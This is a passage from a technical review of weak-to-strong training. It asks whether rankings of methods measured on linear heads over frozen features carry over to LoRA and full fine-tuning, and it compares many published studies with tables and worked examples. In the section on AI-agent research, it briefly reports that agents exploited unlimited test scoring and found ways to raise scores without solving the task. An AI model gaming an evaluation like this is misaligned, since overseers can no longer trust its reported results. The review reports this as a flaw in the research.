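where w is the accuracy of the labels. At w = 0.7, a one-point gain in accuracy raises agreement by only 0.4 points, so detecting it takes about six times as many validation examples as it would with correct labels.

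In Toner and Storkey's experiments, early stopping on noisy labels worked better than the theory guarantees. It did about as well as early stopping on correct labels in 93% of settings, including many with non-uniform errors. However, the errors were synthetic, and the method began to fail once the correct label was no longer the most likely one for each input. When a weak supervisor is wrong about an input, the correct label is not the most likely one, because the supervisor gives the same wrong answer every time.

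Results are worse when the labels are less artificial. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested several methods for learning from labels that came from sources such as keyword rules. On eight language datasets, choosing the methods' settings by agreement with weak validation labels did no better than choosing them at random.

In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022), using 100 correct labels to choose what fraction of the weak labels to keep helped roughly as much as using a full validation set. Choosing a checkpoint with only 100 correct labels was less reliable. But Zhu and colleagues found that training directly on the correct labels often beat the specialised methods once there were more than about ten per class, so a comparison that uses correct labels for tuning should include a student trained on them.

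*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) develops ways to combine a small set of correct labels with a large pool of model-generated ones. Its labelling model is typically larger than the model under test, and a weak supervisor's labels are less helpful. The simplest method takes the student's agreement with the supervisor on the pool, then adds the student's accuracy minus its agreement on the correctly labelled examples. Suppose there are 200 correct labels, the supervisor is 70% accurate, and the student is 74% accurate and agrees with the supervisor 87% of the time. The combined estimate then has a standard error of 3.8 points, higher than the 3.1 points from using the 200 correct labels alone.

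### What Burns and colleagues held out

For language tasks, Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, leaving out the full GPT-4 model and the other 14 datasets. The final results therefore tested whether the settings carried over to a larger student and to new tasks. A method that did well only because its settings suited the eight datasets should have lost its advantage on the others.

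This design doesn't remove every bias. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against correct labels many times while developing the methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the tasks throughout. Such checks can influence the form of a loss even if they don't determine its final settings. The median PGR also covers all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning. The confidence loss had a higher maximum α for the largest students, a choice presumably based on models just below GPT-4 in size.

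Repeated scoring can do more damage when the search is automated. Wen and colleagues let their AI agents submit predictions for scoring without limit. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the best one and used it to train the next generation, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. When the researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on new datasets, they allowed new settings but no changes to the methods, which is a sensible rule for any rerun.

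### Rerunning in stages

Cheap experiments cannot establish by themselves that their results carry over. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that researchers can check this only with additional larger runs. They also separate the risk of using a smaller model, which may respond differently from the target, from the risk of using a cheaper treatment, which may measure a different effect. Training a head on the target model carries the second risk, and fully fine-tuning a small model carries the first. A staged design can use both:

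1. Train heads on the target model's stored features with every method.
2. Train the target model with LoRA, or fully fine-tune a smaller model.
3. Fully fine-tune the target model with the methods that still look worth the compute.

For the second stage, a small model is the better choice if the main doubt is whether letting the features change will alter the ranking of methods, and LoRA on the target model is better if the main doubt is about model size. The confidence loss helped Burns and colleagues' largest students but not their smaller ones, so a poor result on a small model is not enough to reject that loss.

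Each stage needs its own plain student and its own ceiling, both trained in the same way as the other students at that stage. Each stage also needs at least one method that lost in the head-only test. If a researcher reruns only the winners and they all beat plain training, the researcher can't tell whether the rejected methods would have beaten it too.

Randomly choosing which rejected method to rerun gives a fair estimate of how often the frozen-feature test rejects methods wrongly. If 30% of rejections are wrong, one random pick has a 30% chance of finding a wrongly rejected method, and one pick in each of five separate projects has an 83% chance of finding at least one. If theory suggests that a particular rejected method would benefit from letting the features change during training, rerunning that method is more likely to expose a mistake but gives a less representative estimate.

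### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher compares plain training, a confidence loss, filtering, early stopping and bootstrapping on three datasets. The table shows invented gains in accuracy over plain training, averaged over several splits.

| Method (head-only) | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | +2.1 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
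| Filtering | +1.8 | −0.3 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| Early stopping | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Bootstrapping | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

If the difference between any two methods has a standard error of 0.4 points on one dataset, the standard error is about 0.23 points when the difference is averaged over all three. By the two-standard-error rule, the confidence loss and filtering tie on average, and so do early stopping and plain training. The other eight of the ten pairs have a clear order. But the difference between the confidence loss and filtering has opposite signs on datasets 2 and 3, so it would be a mistake to rerun only one of them. Results on three datasets are also weak evidence about a fourth. The confidence loss's gain varies so much between datasets that a 95% interval for its average gain on similar datasets runs from roughly −1 to +4 points.

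The compute budget is 28 units, where one unit is the compute needed to fully fine-tune the target model once on one dataset. A small-model run takes 0.1 units. Early stopping needs no separate runs because the researcher can save checkpoints from the plain run. That leaves five runs per dataset and split: plain training, the confidence loss, filtering, bootstrapping and the ceiling. Running all five on the target with two splits would take 30 units, which is over budget.

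The researcher therefore starts with full fine-tuning of a small model. The 30 runs use 3 units of compute, and bootstrapping's intermediate models add at most another 0.6. Suppose the average gains are 1.5 points for filtering, 1.0 for early stopping, 0.9 for bootstrapping and −0.2 for the confidence loss. Filtering goes forward, and so does the confidence loss, because it did well on the target's own features and may need a large student. Bootstrapping goes forward as the method that lost when only heads were trained, and its gain under full fine-tuning makes it a more interesting choice.

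The remaining 24.4 units pay for these runs on the target model:

| Target runs | Splits per dataset | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, with early-stopping checkpoints | 2 | 6 |
| Confidence loss | 2 | 6 |
| Filtering | 2 | 6 |
| Bootstrapping, including small intermediate models | 1 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 3 |

The ceiling needs only one split because it cannot change how the methods rank within a dataset. One split is a noisy test of bootstrapping, but it could still reveal a large mistake. The researcher should write down the eight predicted pairs and the rule for ties before starting.

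The head-only test would be uninformative if only about half of those pairs came out in the predicted order, the errors were spread across methods and datasets, and choosing the winner on heads gave no less regret than choosing at random. The spread matters because a single misplaced method can also put half the pairs in the wrong order. If bootstrapping came first and the others kept their predicted order, only four of the eight pairs would match, but the test might still be useful for methods other than bootstrapping.

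The target runs also have to give consistent results across splits, or they are too noisy to use for judging the heads. Even then, one project can't settle the question, because τ averaged over three datasets has a standard deviation of about 0.24 for unrelated rankings of five methods. A result near zero would therefore not rule out a modest real relationship.

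## Which method rankings have held in larger training runs

Researchers have tested methods by training linear heads on frozen features since the OpenAI paper that introduced weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues found these heads very useful for quickly trying out methods, datasets and ideas, because the trends resembled those under full fine-tuning, even though the scores were lower. For example, the confidence loss and bootstrapping both gave positive results on linear heads early in the project.

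### What the original claim leaves out

The head-only results that Burns and colleagues published to support this claim cover only plain training, with one set of heads trained on correct labels and the other on labels from weaker heads. They published no scores for heads trained with the confidence loss or through a chain of models, so outsiders can't check how much either method gained or which did better. The published scores support the narrower conclusion that strong students outperform weak supervisors in both head-only training and full fine-tuning.

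It is also unclear how many methods failed on heads. Suppose the team had tried six methods on heads and taken only the best two to full fine-tuning. Even if both worked there, some of the other four might have worked too, and the team wouldn't have found out. Burns and colleagues list methods that brought no improvement, including a consistency loss on rephrased questions, a loss designed for noisy labels and a running average of the model's weights. They don't compare head-only and full fine-tuning results for any of these. The only conflict they record between the two settings is that the entropy and squared-distance losses helped heads but generally did worse than the main confidence loss under fine-tuning.

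The best method in full fine-tuning varied by task, so there was no single ranking for heads trained on frozen features to predict. The confidence loss did best on language tasks, bootstrapping did best on chess, and extra training on the text of the data did best on reward modelling.

### Losses and filters with LoRA

EleutherAI compared more methods on openly available models. It trained Llama 3 8B students on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B for three epochs, using rank-8 LoRA adapters and early stopping based on held-out weak labels. It started with 25 datasets but excluded four on which the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all nearly perfect.

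The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21 datasets, but this is only weak evidence of an average gain, for the reasons given earlier about counting wins. Two other losses were not convincingly better than cross-entropy either. One put the student's unrounded predictions into the target, which amounts to an entropy penalty. The other skipped examples on which the student was already confident.

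A small effect is roughly what we would expect from the OpenAI results for models of this size. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 had about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Llama 3 8B would then have used about 16 millionths of GPT-4's training compute. In that range, the confidence loss made little difference to OpenAI's students too. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that EleutherAI's result doesn't contradict the large gain with GPT-4 as the student.

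EleutherAI also trained probes on the frozen activations of Llama's middle layer, using logistic regression and a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours. It used them in three ways:

- as classifiers in their own right
- to find the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with the probe, and drop them before training the LoRA student
- to relabel the student's training data

All three did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training, although they occasionally beat it on single datasets. A second filter, the existing method TopoFilter, did not help either. Having the trained student relabel its own data to train a fresh copy of itself also did not help.

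EleutherAI compared logistic heads directly with LoRA students, but it trained the heads only in the plain way. If it had also trained heads with the confidence loss on the same stored activations, the results on the 21 datasets would have shown whether a gain on a head predicts a gain with LoRA.

### The same methods on images and text

Jeon and colleagues tested the confidence loss, the adaptive loss and bootstrapping on both images and text. The table gives each method's gain over plain training, in points of accuracy. The image students were linear heads on frozen DINO ViT-B/8 features. The first two review rows use test data similar to the supervisor's training data.

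| Test data and student | Confidence loss | Adaptive loss | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, head | +1.43 | +1.05 | −1.11 |
| iWildCam, head | +1.15 | +1.10 | +1.94 |
| Camelyon17, head | +1.07 | +0.02 | +3.01 |
| FMoW, head | −0.93 | −0.11 | +0.29 |
| Reviews, Llama 8B | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Reviews, Qwen 7B | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.29 |
| Reviews by new people, Llama 8B | −0.41 | −0.72 | −0.01 |
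| Reviews by new people, Qwen 7B | −0.57 | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Reviews by new people, Qwen 14B | −0.15 | −0.77 | −0.97 |
| Medical questions, Meditron 7B | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Medical questions, Meditron 70B | −0.03 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

The confidence loss helped on three of the four image datasets but in only one of the seven text comparisons. The text students may have been heads too, so this doesn't necessarily show a head-only result failing in larger models. An image run used stored features and took at most an hour on one consumer graphics card, while a text run took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Training a head on stored features would take far less computing time than that, so the text runs either trained more than a head or recomputed the features on every pass.

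The difference between images and text also appeared in other model pairs. Jeon and colleagues tested four more image pairs and four more text pairs, with GPT-2 as the text supervisor. The confidence loss raised the average PGR in all four image pairs, by 0.15 to 8 points, and lowered it in all four text pairs, by 0.15 to 1.6 points. The cause could be the kind of data, which weights were trained, or both.

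Method rankings also differ among the head-only experiments. Bootstrapping was the best of the four methods (counting plain training) on the three datasets that differed from the supervisor's training data, but the worst on ImageNet. Kendall's τ between the ImageNet and iWildCam rankings is 0, although both experiments trained a linear head on the same network. Some of this variation is noise. If we treat the ten runs as independent and count differences under two standard errors as ties, all the ImageNet differences are clear, but the only clear differences on the other image datasets are bootstrapping's gains on iWildCam and Camelyon17.

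Bootstrapping may have done poorly on ImageNet because the intermediate model, DINO ResNet-50, was too weak. A head on its features reached only about 64% accuracy even with correct labels, while the larger network reached 66.8% by learning directly from AlexNet. In a closely related experiment, the ResNet-50 head trained on AlexNet's labels was about 62% accurate, so its labels were better than AlexNet's, yet the final student did worse with them than with AlexNet's. The two DINO networks were pretrained in the same way, which probably made the intermediate's mistakes easier for the student to copy.

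The choice of supervisor also affects the ranking. When Jeon and colleagues averaged results over supervisors with three different architectures, the confidence loss scored 1.6 points lower than plain training on the same three shifted datasets. They again trained only a head.

Another study of frozen image features suggests that the head's starting weights matter. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They found that ordinary linear heads often ended up close to the weak supervisor's accuracy. Their alternative starts with one vector per class, set to CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and trains these vectors on the weak labels. It improved on strong baselines by 3.67% across six styles of image. CLIP stayed frozen throughout, so the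 experiment does not show whether the advantage would hold under fine-tuning.

### Selective training and the losses that studies share

A relabelling method came first in all six comparisons by Lang and colleagues. They trained Qwen-14B to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using correct labels from ARC, a set of science exam questions. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, which the method first adjusts slightly towards the labels of similar examples.

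This selective method beat plain training by 2.5 to 5.4 points, but it used correct ARC labels that the other methods did not. With the stronger of the two supervisors, training a student on the ARC task while leaving all the weak labels unchanged gained 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA, a set of commonsense reading questions. The full method gained about 2.5 points on each. So on SciQ and BoolQ, most of the improvement could come from the extra training task instead of the choice of labels.

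Lang and colleagues did not test the selective method on heads, so the comparison is limited to the losses that other studies also used. The table shows how often each loss came out ahead and includes results from two studies covered earlier.

| Study | Trained part | Confidence loss beats plain | Adaptive loss beats plain | Confidence beats adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, images | Head | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
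| Jeon and colleagues, text | Unclear | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| EleutherAI | LoRA | 16 of 21 | – | – |
| Lang and colleagues | Apparently whole model | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Guo and colleagues | Whole model | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Whole model | 7 of 12 | – | – |

The confidence loss beat plain training in 29 of the 41 comparisons that used LoRA or apparently trained the whole model, and in three of the four that trained only a head. This is the best evidence of a ranking that holds in both kinds of training, but many of the margins were small, and the text results from Jeon and colleagues conflict with it.

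The order of the two confidence losses is less certain. The fixed loss beat the adaptive one in 12 of the 18 comparisons that were not ties. If each comparison were a coin toss, the fixed loss would win at least 12 about 12% of the time. The comparisons also share models and datasets, which weakens the evidence further.

Results conflict more clearly for the product loss, which computes its targets from both models' probabilities. Burns and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did much worse than the main confidence loss, but they didn't specify whether they trained heads or whole models. Lang and colleagues found that the two losses performed equally well on average, with differences from −1.2 to +1.6 points.

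The conditions under which the confidence loss helps may carry over to larger training runs better than its rank does. As argued earlier, the loss should help most when the plain student is well ahead of its supervisor. On the four image datasets, the loss added 1.4 points where the plain head led its supervisor by 11.9, 1.2 where it led by 3.0, and 1.1 where it led by 0.9, but subtracted 0.9 where it trailed by 0.5. Lang and colleagues' results with GPT-2 as the supervisor follow the same pattern. The loss added 4.3 points on SciQ, where the plain student led by 13.2, and 1.4 on CosmosQA, where it led by 4.8, but subtracted 3.7 on BoolQ, where it led by only 1.0.

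The pattern was weaker with their stronger supervisor, where a lead of 1.9 points came with a gain of 1.7 points, but a lead of 2.2 points came with no gain. It also failed for the 14-billion-parameter student that Jeon and colleagues trained on reviews. That student led by 4.6 points but gained nothing from the loss.

### When the test data change

A method's rank can also depend on the test data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* trains reward models with rank-16 LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, then tests them on the dataset they were trained on and on others of the same general kind. Plain training and the confidence loss behaved similarly. Both could do well on the dataset used for training, but their results on the others were unstable.

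For example, one Qwen student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset. A figure that high means the supervisor and the ceiling had almost the same score. On another harmlessness dataset, the student scored 0.39 points below its supervisor on the study's net measure.

The method with the best balance between the two kinds of test penalizes changes that move the student's activations away from those of the pretrained model. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. On one unseen dataset, it raised the student's lead over its supervisor from 0.60 to 4.41 points.

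A head-only test can't evaluate a penalty on changes to the features, because the penalty is always zero when the features are frozen. Freezing the features is also the most extreme form of this penalty, so heads might generalize better to new data than fine-tuned students do, and a ranking of methods measured on familiar data might not apply to new data.

### Methods found by AI agents

The automated research project by Wen and colleagues includes an attempt to apply a method from a small model to a much larger one. The small-scale work used chat-preference data, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The test set combined new examples from the training sources with examples from two other benchmarks.

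As described earlier, two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 by tuning existing methods, and the agents then reached 0.97. The existing methods were:

- training on all the weak labels
- training on the most confident weak labels
- drawing answers out of the strong model without any labels
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked for 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

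The table shows five of the agents' methods.

| Method | What it takes from the untrained strong model | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolutionary search | A probe trained without labels on its activations | Samples examples more often when probe and label agree | 0.93 |
| Posterior labelling | Its choices between two replies under several prompts | Replaces each label with a corrected probability | 0.78 |
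| Overlap density | Stored features | Keeps the half that best fits the features | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Nothing | Trains on the most confident half first, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Nothing | Softens labels that the student has trouble learning | 0.62 |

Three of the five methods use the frozen strong model to judge or correct the weak labels, but all five then fine-tune a student, so these scores do not show how the methods would rank if the student were only a head trained on frozen features. The top method in the table also averages the predictions of 16 students, which may account for part of its lead.

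Overlap density resembles the filters that failed for EleutherAI. It combines the probe and neighbour checks described under reweighting with two other measures. Unlike those filters, it tests each label with a probe trained on other examples, and it drops half of the data instead of a tenth. Either difference might explain why it worked. The agents could also score their methods an unlimited number of times, which may have helped them choose settings that suited this test set.

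Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, gives results for two of the methods on new tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 at judging code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

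The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem. The researchers disqualified the cases they detected and recommend testing any method that agents find on entirely new datasets.

### Posterior labelling on Claude Sonnet 4

The method that the researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4 was posterior labelling. It treats the correct answer as unknown and combines two sources of evidence about it:

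1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, by finding the error rates that best explain all the weak labels.
3. Combine the strong model's preference with the weak label using Bayes' rule, which gives a new probability for each answer.
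4. Fine-tune the student on these probabilities, then use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat once.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. On examples like this one, the supervisor chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The new probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

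The label therefore favours A instead of the supervisor's choice, B. If the strong model had given A only a 52% chance, the result would be about 38%, and the label would still favour B. With these error rates, the label favours A only when the strong model gives A a probability above about 64%.

Wen and colleagues applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, using chat-helpfulness data in Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels.

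They suspect the problem is how they asked for those preferences. They had the model choose A or B in a single token and did not try letting it reason first. Measuring the preferences requires no training, so a researcher could check whether they are strong enough on new data before starting a full run.

The two accounts rank the method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 differently. The shorter one from Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, while the detailed account calls it one of the top-performing ideas and gives it a PGR of 0.78. The detailed account is probably right, since the best method scored 0.97. If so, we can infer little about the best method from this one's failure.

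The trial tests transfer from a small model to a large one. No head-only experiment came before it, so it doesn't test transfer from a head to a whole model. It also changed the data and the training system at the same time. Testing on small models could also lead researchers to reject methods that would work on larger ones. Wen and colleagues note that ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models but might work with more capable ones.

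A follow-up project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), covers ten kinds of misbehaviour but does not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### The record for each method

In this table, larger runs include both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The last column rates the evidence on whether the head-only result held. For posterior labelling, the comparison is instead between a small and a large model.

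| Method | Head-only result | Larger-run result | Did it hold? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Positive in OpenAI's early tests; beat plain training on 3 of 4 image datasets | Large gain with GPT-4 as the student; small or mixed effects in most later tests | Usually beat plain training in both, but by very different amounts | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size |
| Entropy and squared-distance losses | Positive in OpenAI's early tests | Generally worse than the main confidence loss | Possibly not; their order on heads is unpublished | Weak |
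| Adaptive confidence loss | Beat plain training on 3 of 4 image datasets | Best of three losses in one image study; worse than plain training in 4 of 6 language comparisons | No consistent order | Weak |
| Bootstrapping | Positive in OpenAI's early tests; best on three image datasets and worst on ImageNet | Clear gain on chess, little on language tasks, none on reward modelling | Depends on the task | Weak |
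| Early stopping | Helped heads on random features when some labels were random | Unnecessary for large networks with random labels; useful with real weak supervisors | Depends on the kind of error | Weak |
| Filtering and reweighting | No matching comparison of student heads | No gain from EleutherAI's filters; gains from trust functions and overlap density | Unknown | None |
| Posterior labelling | Not tested | PGR of 0.78 with a 4-billion-parameter student; no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Not from the small model to the large one | One trial |
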